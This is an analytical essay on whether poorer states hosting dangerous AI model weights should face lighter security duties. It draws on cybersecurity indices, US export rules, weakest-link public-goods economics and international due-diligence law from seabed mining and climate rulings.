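The standard comparison of countries' cybersecurity is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. It scores 194 countries on laws, technical measures, national organisation, training and cooperation. The average score was 65.7 out of 100, 27% higher than in 2020. The average country was strongest on laws and weakest on technical measures and training.

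| Measure | Countries that have it, of 194 |
|---|---|
| Data protection rules in force | 151 |
| An active national team that responds to computer incidents | 139 |
| A national cybersecurity strategy | 132 |
| A framework for adopting cybersecurity standards | 110 |
| Rules for critical infrastructure | 104 |

More than 50 countries had no active response team, and about 90 had no rules on protecting critical infrastructure, which are the rules a government would most naturally extend to a data centre holding dangerous weights. The agency also found a persistent gap between the least developed countries and developed ones.

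The likely hosts, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the two Gulf states, are among the 46 countries that ITU placed in its top tier. But Ghana and Rwanda are also in the top tier, while Canada and Switzerland are one tier lower. Few engineers would conclude from this that a server in Rwanda is harder to steal from than one in Switzerland.

The index produces such results because it measures what governments have committed to do. A country gets credit for having a strategy, and the agency checks that the document exists. According to the foreword, the next step is to make these efforts effective. A high score does not show whether the response team could detect a foreign intelligence service, or whether a particular data centre limits who can copy a file. The index would therefore be a bad test of which states deserve help with weight security, though a low technical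 score is a reasonable warning.

The index is also ageing. According to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026), the agency is collecting new data until December 2026 and plans to publish in late 2027. A poorer state could host a covered model for a year or more before its score reflected any preparation for doing so.

In 2022, criminals hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, put the damage at about 2.4% of the country's annual output. They argue that investing in AI security helps poorer countries develop by preventing such losses and reassuring investors. This argument is persuasive for protecting hospitals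 and tax offices, whose failure hurts local people, but weaker for protecting a foreign company's model weights, because most victims of a theft might live elsewhere.

### What the United States has asked of hosts

The United States has come closer than any treaty to setting terms for countries that host weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, controlled the export of both advanced chips and model weights. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless a published model was more powerful. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) sets out its three tiers of countries:

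| Tier | Countries | Chips | Covered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners | Few limits for companies based in the tier | Tier 1 companies could store them in a secure facility |
| 2 | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, with separate allowances for approved data centres | Tier 1 companies could store them on the same terms; the US would normally refuse anyone else |
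| 3 | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Normally refused | Outside the exception for Tier 1 companies |

The tiers depended more on how much the US government trusted a country than on how wealthy it was. Switzerland was in the same tier as Chad, and the DR Congo was in the same tier as China. But the security requirements for weights applied to the facility, so an American company would have had to meet the same three paragraphs of security guidelines in Nairobi as in Tokyo. In that respect the duty was based on hazard, though a strict rule also limited whose companies could hold the weights at all.

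Under the framework, a Tier 2 government's national cap could also double if it gave the United States acceptable assurances that it would protect the chips. But approved data centres outside Tier 1 could not train covered models without special permission, so even a government that gave every assurance would still have needed American consent to build its own frontier model. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping fits this arrangement well.

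Nobody found out whether hosts could meet the terms, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, before the storage requirements were due to apply in January 2026. The rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the framework and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, abolished the export category for model weights.

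The new rule is mainly about who uses the chips. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent time on them in another country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 H100s, which would have cost about $24 million in 2025. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

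Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including hidden owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, so it holds host governments partly responsible for what happens inside private data centres.

Some security terms may survive in other arrangements. The Commerce Department extended its scheme for approved foreign buyers to data centres in October 2024, before the diffusion framework, and individual deals such as those with G42 and Humain carry their own conditions. But the new rule's main provisions concern chips and customers, so a data centre in Malaysia could turn away every Chinese customer, as Washington wants, and still keep a dangerous model on a badly protected server.

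## Why does a duty tied to a hazard resist a lighter version?

Emission cuts add up across states, so if one state neglects them, the world loses only that state's share. But a thief may need only one badly guarded copy of a model, so a badly protected server in Malaysia could endanger people elsewhere.

### How efforts combine

Economists commonly describe this difference with three rules for public goods, which benefit everyone, whoever provides them. Hirshleifer (1983) compared the rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total of the individual contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest contribution, so any one contributor can limit the benefit to all. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The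 city's safety may depend on the total work its builders put into a wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or on the height of the tallest of several walls.

*International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid* (Jayaraman and Kanbur, 1999) treats greenhouse gases as an additive problem and immunisation as closer to a weakest-link one. Because emissions cuts add up, exempting a state with 1% of world emissions forgoes at most 1% of the possible cuts, unless emissions move there, as they may have done under Kyoto. A disease, however, can survive wherever few people are vaccinated, no matter how good a rich country's programme is, so leaving even 1% of the world's people out of a vaccination campaign because of where they live can keep the disease a threat to everyone.

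Hirshleifer's main result was that people shirk less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because anyone who slackens immediately gets less and cannot rely on the others to make up for it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same pattern in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

The result is less encouraging when the participants are unequal. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the benefit of a working system against the cost of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant, so whoever has the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Under the summation rule, the participant with the highest ratio does the work and the others contribute nothing. If costs vary, adding participants makes a system more reliable under summation but less reliable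 under the weakest-link rule, since each newcomer may be the least willing yet.

Varian also worked out what would be best for the group. Let *x* be each participant's effort, *P(x)* the chance that the system works, and *P′(x)* the gain in that chance from a little more effort. If everyone values a working system equally, at 1, the best weakest-link outcome has all participants making the same effort, up to the point where

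*P′(x)* = the average of their costs per unit of effort.

Left to themselves, participants stop sooner, where *P′(x)* equals the highest of those costs. One participant's high costs are therefore a reason to lower the standard somewhat for everybody or to share the cost, but never to lower the standard for that participant alone, because the others would then be paying for protection that achieves nothing.

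### Six holders of one model

Weight theft does not follow the weakest-link rule exactly, because a well-guarded site can also be robbed. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each *p* is one holder's chance of losing the weights. Suppose that five holders of the same model each have a 2% chance. The risk for the group is 9.6%. A sixth holder under a lighter duty, with a 30% chance, raises it to 36.7%. These numbers are invented to show how the sum works, and nobody has measured the real ones.

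The result also depends on which sites thieves target. Each percentage in the table is the chance that one serious attempt succeeds. Thieves make six attempts a year, either spread evenly across the sites or all aimed at the weakest one.

| Five holders | Sixth holder | Attempts spread evenly | All attempts at the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each | 2% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2% each | 30% | 36.7% | 88.2% |
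| 1% each | 30% | 33.4% | 88.2% |
| 30% each | 30% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

When the attempts are spread evenly, the total chance of theft falls by only about 3 percentage points if the five careful holders halve their own risk, but by 25 if the sixth meets their standard. The other five still matter, because universal protection lowers the chance of theft by 77 points compared with six careless holders. Exempting one holder keeps most of that reduction but loses about a third, twice the one-sixth that an additive problem would suggest.

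When thieves choose the weakest site, exempting the sixth holder leaves the group as exposed as if nobody had taken any care, and extra spending by the other five does not reduce the risk. The 88.2% chance of theft is an upper limit, because guards who noticed the first attempt would probably improve their defences before the sixth. A single attempt would have a 30% chance of success, which would still depend only on the weakest site.

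Real thieves probably fall between these extremes. An intelligence service can take its time comparing targets, while a criminal may attack whichever company employs someone he can bribe. A treaty with lighter duties for some states would help both, because they could use a published list of those states to decide where to look.

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* objects that properly designed secure systems are over-engineered like aircraft, not linked like chains, so one failure does not bring down the whole. This is true of a good data centre, where a thief who gets past one layer of defence meets another. But separate copies of a model do not protect one another, because a thief who breaks through every layer in one country has the weights without facing the defences in the other five.

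How much risk a lighter duty adds also depends on who is likely to attack. On RAND's scale, lowering one site from level 4 to level 3 would expose the weights to leading state hacking groups, while amateurs should still fail. The concession adds little risk unless such a group wants the model, in which case the lower level may offer very little resistance. Varian adds an attacker to his model and finds that the side with the lower cost relative to its stakes has the advantage. A government that gains little from protecting the weights would therefore be at a disadvantage against an intelligence service that wants them very much.

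### Copies, victims and lenient hosts

The sum uses the chance of at least one theft because the first theft can do most of the damage. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel describe how quickly published models spread. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, holds thousands of versions of open models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed. After OpenAI published its gpt-oss model in 2025, hundreds of such versions appeared. Stolen weights could spread similarly if the thief posted them online. A spy agency would be more likely to keep them secret, in which case a second theft by someone else could still do serious harm.

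A state that starts cutting emissions ten years late still reduces the total, but a holder that improves its security after a theft can't get the stolen copy back. If the sixth holder in the example had three years to reach the common standard and its risk of theft stayed at 30% a year, it would have a 66% chance of losing the weights before the deadline.

A thief also needs enough computing power to run the model. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026) that publishing the most advanced Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale. That may stop hobbyists, but it is less likely to stop organised criminals, who can rent chips and may not need many. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a long simulated attack on a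 company network by one large open model cost about $46 at advertised prices.

Much of the harm from a theft is likely to fall outside the country that failed to prevent it, so that country has less reason to spend on security. Suppose a theft from any of the six holders would cause $10 billion of damage, and the sixth holder's country would suffer 1% of it. Suppose also that bringing the sixth site up to standard costs $100 million a year. If attempts are spread evenly across the sites, the improvement lowers the chance of theft by about 25 percentage points. That is worth $2.5 billion a year to the world but only $25 million to the country that hosts the site, so its government would refuse to pay even if it were rich. Lack of money is therefore only one reason a holder state might become the weakest link.

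Lighter duties could also increase the number of weak sites. If one of the five careful holders moved its copy to a second country with a lighter duty, the group's risk would rise from 36.7% to 54.8%, assuming attempts are spread evenly. International judges rejected lower standards for deep-sea mining partly because they feared such "sponsoring States of convenience". Companies already choose sites for cheap power, land and permits, and a lighter duty would make some of those sites cheaper still, although saving on security alone would be a strange reason to move weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. If the weights are stolen, the owner loses only its investment and reputation, while other people bear most of the damage from a cyberattack that uses them.

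### When open models catch up

A thief gains little from stealing a model's weights if anyone can download an equally capable model. The case for a strict duty therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three or four months in general ability. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. In *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, the research group Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months for January to May 2026 and compares it to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

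For cyberattacks, one of the dangers that a weight security duty is meant to prevent, the gap is somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and longer attacks on simulated networks with no active defenders. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for GLM-5.3. More recently, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model, whose weights came out in November, had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated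 networks. The gap had stayed roughly the same while both open and closed models became more capable.

The choice of test changes these figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was on a par with a frontier model from February on cyber but with one from the previous December overall (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the longer estimate may be closer to the truth.

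A gap of a few months between guarded and open models weakens the case for guarding any one model for years. The strict duty to guard a model could lapse once an open model can do the same dangerous things. It could lapse for every holder at once, in California as well as in Kenya, because the reason would be the reduced hazard, not the holder's income.

The months before that point are valuable because, as AISI describes them, they give defenders time to prepare while the most capable systems are still behind safeguards. Even over six months, the sixth holder in the example would have a 16% chance of losing the weights. A working data centre also replaces old models with new ones, so it may always hold a model that open models have not yet matched. Its security therefore has to be permanent, even if the duty for each model is short.

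An average score can also hide a larger gap in a particular ability. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch. But *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, reports that it was far behind the leading American models when AISI and CAISI tested it on offensive cyber tasks. Before lifting the duty, a treaty body would have to compare the abilities that made a model dangerous. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Those unreleased models would be the most valuable to steal, and poorer states probably hold few of them.

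The gap could widen again if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. Cheung and Wang report that Chinese legal scholars and state media are discussing a tiered system that would keep the most sensitive models closed. At meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, Chinese officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as a national security offence. If China adopts these ideas, there will be more weights to guard, and the Chinese government will have its own reasons to want them guarded well abroad.

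### Weaker models, rich holders and other routes

A poorer state may hold only models that could do little harm if stolen. A hazard-based duty would already allow looser security for those models, whether the state holding them is rich or poor, so the poorer state does not need the climate principle. The treaty would need a good test of how dangerous a model is, since a thief might retrain a modest model for one harmful purpose.

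The weakest holder may also be rich. The leaks of leading models that RAND counted involved Meta, an American company, and Mistral, a French one. Suppose one of five rich holders has the 30% risk, while the other four and a poorer sixth holder have 2% each. Letting the poorer holder's risk rise to 5% would increase the total risk only from 36.7% to 38.7% if attempts are spread evenly, and not at all if thieves choose the weakest site. A poorer state could therefore reasonably refuse to pay for strict protection until the rich holder improves. But that reason ends once the rich state complies, and it doesn't help a poorer state that is itself the weakest holder.

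Thieves may not need to visit a storage site in a poorer country, because they can bribe an engineer at the developer's headquarters or steal the password of someone who manages several data centres from California. The formula assumes that thefts at different sites are independent, so it is wrong in such cases. A single stolen password could open all six sites, and raising the standard at the sixth would not help if the password still worked there. A strict duty on host states would then have to come with an equally strict one on the developer and its home government.

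Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. It needs only access to the service, so guarding the weights cannot prevent it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the cyber tests. If so, distillation reproduces some abilities much better than others, and the full weights are still worth stealing. If it improves enough to reproduce the dangerous abilities too, the case for expensive security will weaken at every site, whatever the host's income.

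### Why richer states might pay

Rich states have a selfish reason to help the weakest holder. Suppose one of them would suffer a fifth of the $10 billion damage. If it paid the full $100 million to bring the sixth site up to standard, it would cut its expected losses by about $500 million a year. Halving the risk at its own site instead would save it about $13 million a year. If thieves choose the weakest site, helping would save it about $1.5 billion a year, while halving the risk at home would save nothing.

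In the economic models, this reason for aid is absent when contributions add up and both countries are equally efficient. A transfer of money then changes nothing, because the recipient raises its contribution by exactly as much as the donor cuts its own. Under the weakest-link rule, Jayaraman and Kanbur show that a transfer can leave both countries better off, because the poorer country can afford to contribute more and the donor's own contribution is no longer wasted. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) likewise finds that lowering even one participant's costs benefits everyone.

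Whether the donor gains depends on how it gives. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) models two countries that would each like to spend the same share, *a*, of their wealth on the shared good. The rich country gains from sending cash only if the poor one holds less than *a*/(1 + *a*) of their combined wealth. That limit is a third if *a* is one half, but security is a small part of any national budget. If *a* is 1%, the limit is just under 1%, because the recipient spends only a cent of each extra dollar on the shared good. A donor can avoid this loss by paying for guards and equipment directly. With *a* still at 1%, the same model implies that the rich country gains from paying for the poor country's whole contribution whenever the poor one holds less than about 19% of their combined wealth.

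Lei and colleagues also ran an experiment with 140 students in New Zealand, mostly in pairs of one rich and one poor player over 30 rounds. The theory predicted that cash and aid in kind would work equally well for the amounts the researchers chose. Cash did better when the rich player started with 6.25 units and the poor player with 3.75, but aid in kind did better when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind, even when it was not in their interest. The pairs generally contributed too little in every version. Students playing for about 20 New Zealand dollars are weak evidence about governments, but the result for very unequal pairs agrees with what the model implies for a small budget item like security.

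Among the donors, the problem is additive again, because the result depends on their total contribution. Several rich states would benefit if one of them paid, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. A country that expects to bear much of the damage, as the United States might, could still find it worth paying alone.

A donor also needs a way to ensure that its help leads to security. Jayaraman and Kanbur warn that a donor who cares about the recipient may be unable to carry out a threat to cut off aid. A selfish donor has a similar problem here, because if it stopped paying for the guards, it would endanger its own citizens. The host could exploit this by spending less of its own money. The donor is in a stronger position if the weights belong to one of its companies, since it can threaten to remove the copy instead.

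Removing the copy may also be the cheapest solution. Without a sixth holder, the risk in the example falls to 9.6%, below the 11.4% that spending the $100 million would achieve. A purely selfish rich state would therefore pay only if it wanted the copy to stay or could not have it removed. It might want the copy to stay because its companies profit from the site, or because the host will sign a treaty only in exchange for access to the model. If a poorer state's own developer trained the model, foreign governments cannot simply order the developer to delete the weights, so paying to protect them may be the best option left.

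## Does international law expect less care from poorer states?

Even without the climate treaties, every state has a duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The standard of care is due diligence, so courts ask what the state did to prevent the harm and do not find it at fault merely because harm occurred.

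International law requires more care from a state when an activity is more dangerous, but judges also consider what the state is able to do. These considerations can conflict when a poorer state has a dangerous model in its territory, because the danger is a reason for strict supervision while the state's lack of means is a reason for some leniency.

### A minimum for every government

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) give the most detailed account of the duty. The Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to write down and develop international law. States have not turned the articles into a treaty, but international judges cite them when explaining what due diligence requires.

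Under Article 3, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. According to the commentary, the care required is proportional to the hazard. Ultrahazardous activities, where a disaster is unlikely but would be very grave, require stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. The state must also keep up with technology, because measures that were once sufficient may become inadequate.

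The International Law Commission accepts that a state with a strong economy and advanced institutions owes more care than one that is "not so well placed". But it holds that even the poorest state must be vigilant, use the infrastructure it has and monitor hazardous activities on its territory.

Suppose two countries each have a chemical plant near a border. The richer country might need a specialised inspectorate with its own laboratory. The poorer country could employ fewer inspectors and send samples to a laboratory abroad, but it would still have to license the plant, visit it and close it if necessary.

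Other articles set out part of what this minimum requires. A state must look for hazardous activities on its territory, require prior authorisation for them and base its decision on an assessment of the harm they could do abroad. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, the state must act and, where necessary, end the activity. The state does not have to run the activity itself or pay for its safety equipment. According to the commentary, the operator is expected to bear the costs of prevention and the state to pay for supervision.

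A state that cannot manage alone must ask for help. Article 4 requires the states concerned to seek assistance from international organisations "as necessary", and each must do so even if the others do not. However, the articles do not oblige anyone to provide the help. International organisations need only follow their own rules, and the Commission only encourages states that are not involved to cooperate.

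The articles also allow some delay, for rich and poor states alike. When a state first accepts them, the operators of existing activities may need "a suitable period of time" to meet the authorisation rules, and the government decides whether those activities may continue in the meantime. New activities still need authorisation before they start.

Poorer states can find further support in a principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the commentary, that environmental standards used in some countries may impose unwarranted costs on others, particularly developing ones. But the Commission also cites a similar principle from 1972, which leaves room for criteria agreed by the international community. So if states agreed on a common security level for model weights, a poorer state would find it harder to insist on a lower national one.

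### Equal duties for sponsors of seabed mining

The clearest ruling against lighter duties for poorer states is *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It concerns mining on the deep seabed, outside any country's waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a very small Pacific island state, wanted to know what a sponsor would owe because it feared that a serious accident could cost more money than it had.

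ITLOS concluded that the general rules on sponsors' responsibilities and liability apply equally to developed and developing states. It relied partly on the wording of the convention, which gives developing states special treatment only where a provision specifically grants it. Several provisions grant it, on matters such as reserved mining areas, technology and training, but the general rules do not.

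The judges also feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get looser rules and supervision. If such sponsoring states "of convenience" became common, the highest standards would no longer apply everywhere. Lighter duties for data centres in poorer states could create the same incentive.

Sponsoring states have equal duties, but what those duties require can differ. ITLOS held that riskier activities require stricter care, so a state must supervise actual mining more closely than a search for minerals. States must also take precautions, which means acting against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain. ITLOS held that these requirements may be stricter for developed sponsors, because the mining regulations refer to a Rio principle under which states apply precaution "according to their capabilities". The regulations for some minerals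 also require "best environmental practices", but the reference to capabilities does not cover that obligation, so it applies equally to poorer sponsors.

According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a state's capability depends on its scientific knowledge and technical expertise in the relevant field, so the label "developing" is not decisive. On this test, China would have a weak case for leniency in securing AI models. A rich Gulf state with few security specialists might have a stronger one, though it could afford to hire more.

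There is some tension in this reasoning, because ITLOS also called precaution an integral part of due diligence, which every sponsor owes equally. If a poorer state may take fewer precautions, its duty is not identical in every respect. The most natural reading is that all sponsors have the same duty and face the same consequences for breaching it, but a poorer one may have to do less about dangers that science has not yet established. Even then, it must not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks".

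The opinion should have eased Nauru's fear. A sponsoring state is not liable for damage caused by a company's breach of the rules if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for making the company comply. A small state therefore has to pay for careful regulation, but not for damage the company causes despite it.

### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

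A group of small island states later asked the same tribunal about climate change. ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) reports that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the sea, and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. The tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm, and said it can be stricter still where pollution reaches other states. But how each state implements the standard may vary with its capabilities and resources.

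*“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes more of the reasoning. The climate principle does not appear in the law of the sea convention, but the tribunal accepted that necessary measures may differ between developed and developing states. A state with greater capabilities and sufficient resources has to do more than one that is less well placed. The International Law Commission wrote something very similar in 2001.

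EJIL: Talk! criticises the tribunal for not explaining what stringent care involves or who decides whether a state's precautions are enough. This makes it hard to tell whether a state is implementing a fixed standard in its own way or failing to meet it. If a poor state inspects a power station every five years and a rich one every year, the poor state could call this a difference in implementation, while its neighbour could call it a breach.

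ITLOS was firmer about assistance, finding that states have a specific obligation to help developing states, particularly vulnerable ones, deal with this pollution by providing expertise, technology and capacity-building. The obligation comes from Article 202 of the convention, which is about the marine environment, so a poorer state could not use it to demand help with a data centre.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reached a similar conclusion about customary law, which applies even to states that have left the climate treaties. Courts usually decide case by case what due diligence requires. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) explains that the ICJ thought it could identify a general standard for the climate because the risk is indisputably established and threatens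 every state. The court made this stringent standard subject to common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities.

According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), states have a duty "to use all means at their disposal" to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A poorer state has fewer means, but it must still use those it has. The duty also extends to controlling companies. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* reports that the ICJ found a state may be responsible for failing to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private emissions.

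Neither climate opinion is binding, although both carry great weight. A month after the second, the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, restated the law in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The resolution lists, without ranking them, the factors that determine the care required, including the probability and degree of risk, the available technology and each state's capabilities and resources. Where harm could be serious or irreversible, due diligence includes appropriate precautions, but the same factors still apply, including a state's means.

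### What the ICJ left unclear about the past

The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities considers both states' contributions to climate change and their capabilities. In ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?*, Wassim Dbouk, a policy researcher and UN climate negotiator, argues that the ICJ acknowledged both but gave only capability a practical role. The court placed climate change within the general duty to prevent harm and treated due diligence as a flexible standard (paragraphs 279–280). It considered each state's capabilities, its "specific situation" and the means at its disposal (paragraphs 290–292). In Dbouk's reading, the court did not explain there how a state's past emissions should change what it must do now.

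Dbouk thinks this omission weakens poor states' case when they ask for money. If history does not affect legal duties, rich states can present climate finance as generosity instead of something they owe. The court may also have treated today's inequality as a neutral starting point, although the history that produced the emissions also helped determine which states now have the means to act.

The criticism is fair for the customary duty, but past emissions matter elsewhere in the opinion. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the standard for pledges under the Paris Agreement depends partly on a state's contribution to cumulative emissions. According to ASIL, the court also found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution, including historical emissions. This could matter when someone seeks to hold a state responsible for a breach. Past emissions therefore affect what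 a state must pledge and perhaps what it must repair, but their effect on the everyday care it must take remains uncertain.

For AI, the uncertainty makes it hard to argue from customary law that the United States must do more simply because its companies built the most dangerous models. It is easier to argue that the United States must do more because it has more money and expertise.

### Which parts of the duty can be lighter?

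The 2011 ruling on equal duties and the later opinions on capabilities conflict less than they appear to. In 2011 the judges decided that developing states were not under a lesser duty. The 2024 and 2025 opinions dealt with how much each state had to do to fulfil its duty, and allowed for differences in means.

| Part of the duty | Can it be lighter for a poorer state? | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
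| Having a duty of care at all | No | International Law Commission; ITLOS, 2011 |
| Monitoring hazardous activities on its territory | No, though its methods may be simpler | International Law Commission |
| Following an agreed practice that makes no allowance for capabilities | No | ITLOS, 2011 |
| Seeking help where necessary | No | International Law Commission |
| Taking precautions against uncertain dangers | Yes, but it cannot ignore plausible signs of risk | ITLOS, 2011 |
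| The staff, equipment and money it devotes to prevention | Yes | International Law Commission; ITLOS, 2024 |

The results may also differ because a state can decline to sponsor a mining company but cannot avoid emissions altogether. This difference makes it seem reasonable to treat rich and poor sponsors equally, although the 2011 opinion does not rely on it. A state can usually decline to host a dangerous model, too.

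The best legal argument for expecting less care from poorer states rests on precaution. Nobody knows how likely a theft of weights is or how much harm would follow, which makes much of the spending on security precautionary, and a state with less capability may be allowed to take fewer precautions. However, the possible harm is grave and irreversible, which raises the care expected of every state. The texts do not specify which consideration prevails when a state can afford much less than the hazard requires. Their only clear requirement is that the state maintain some monitoring and vigilance.

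### A poorer state with a dangerous model

No court has ruled on what a state owes other states if thieves steal model weights on its territory. Any answer is an inference from rules that judges and lawyers developed for pollution, mining and war.

The 2001 articles may not apply to stored model weights, because they cover only harm that follows from the physical consequences of an activity. The International Law Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles may cover the danger that the stockpile will explode, but they do not cover the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, since this does not follow from storing them. Stored weights resemble the danger of use in war because they do harm only when somebody decides to misuse them, even if the result is a physical attack on a power grid.

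Older cases are closer to the theft of model weights. In 1872, arbitrators considered Britain's failure to stop a warship, the *Alabama*, from leaving to attack American merchant ships. The ship had been built in an English shipyard for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. The United States argued that Britain's diligence should be "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the power exercising it, so that the standard depended on both danger and capability. Britain wanted a lower standard, the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. According to the International Law Commission, the arbitrators seemed to prefer the American definition, and criticised Britain for overlooking a state's obligation to improve inadequate laws.

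The *Alabama* case resembles a theft of model weights because something dangerous left a country and did its damage elsewhere. But the case was about wartime neutrality, under rules that Britain and the United States had agreed for the arbitration. The shipbuilder was also supplying a customer, whereas the owner of stolen weights is a victim. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ stated a more general rule that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. That rule would cover a government that let criminals attack foreign hospitals from a local data centre, but it is less certain to cover one that failed to stop thieves from copying a file and using it in another country.

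Governments also disagree about whether a binding duty of due diligence applies to computer networks. Costa Rica says that it does, and that states must take basic protective measures "in line with their capabilities". Its examples include laws against cybercrime, a computer emergency team and warnings to states affected by an incident. It does not think that states must monitor all activity on their networks. The British government said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary duty of this kind.

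In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) draw on human rights to argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is irreversible. In their view, the right to life then requires governments to act against the threat in advance.

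If Druzin and colleagues are right, a state could hardly allow a potentially catastrophic model to be stored on an unprotected server. But both parts of their argument, precaution and human rights, are open to challenge. In 2011 ITLOS found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, although it did treat precaution as part of a sponsoring state's due diligence. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or control, while many victims of stolen weights might live elsewhere. The risk of extinction is also too narrow a basis for a general duty to secure weights, because most models worth stealing could help criminals long before any could threaten humanity.

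These sources make it plausible that a duty already exists, but they do not prove it. A treaty could remove the doubt by stating the duty and specifying a security level.

Suppose states have a duty to secure model weights, and an American company loads a dangerous model onto servers in a lower-middle-income country. By analogy with the 2001 articles, the host government would owe that duty because the servers are on its territory. If the United States also had jurisdiction over the company's activities there, it would owe a duty too, and the host's duty would not replace it.

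The host state would be responsible only if it knew or should have known about the danger. A state must take appropriate steps to identify hazardous activities, so the host could not avoid the duty by never asking. It could require any company to report such a model and obtain a licence before bringing it into the country. Even a poor government can usually manage the law and small office this requires, and the company would have to explain what it is storing and how it will protect it.

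The host's poverty would affect how closely it supervised the site. It might rely on an outside auditor where a richer state would send its own engineers, and it might have no intelligence service to warn the company about foreign spies. These differences are consistent with the opinions on capability. But its poverty would be a weak reason to accept a poorly protected server, because the company is expected to pay for prevention and can afford it. If the company did not meet the terms of its licence, the host could order it to remove the weights.

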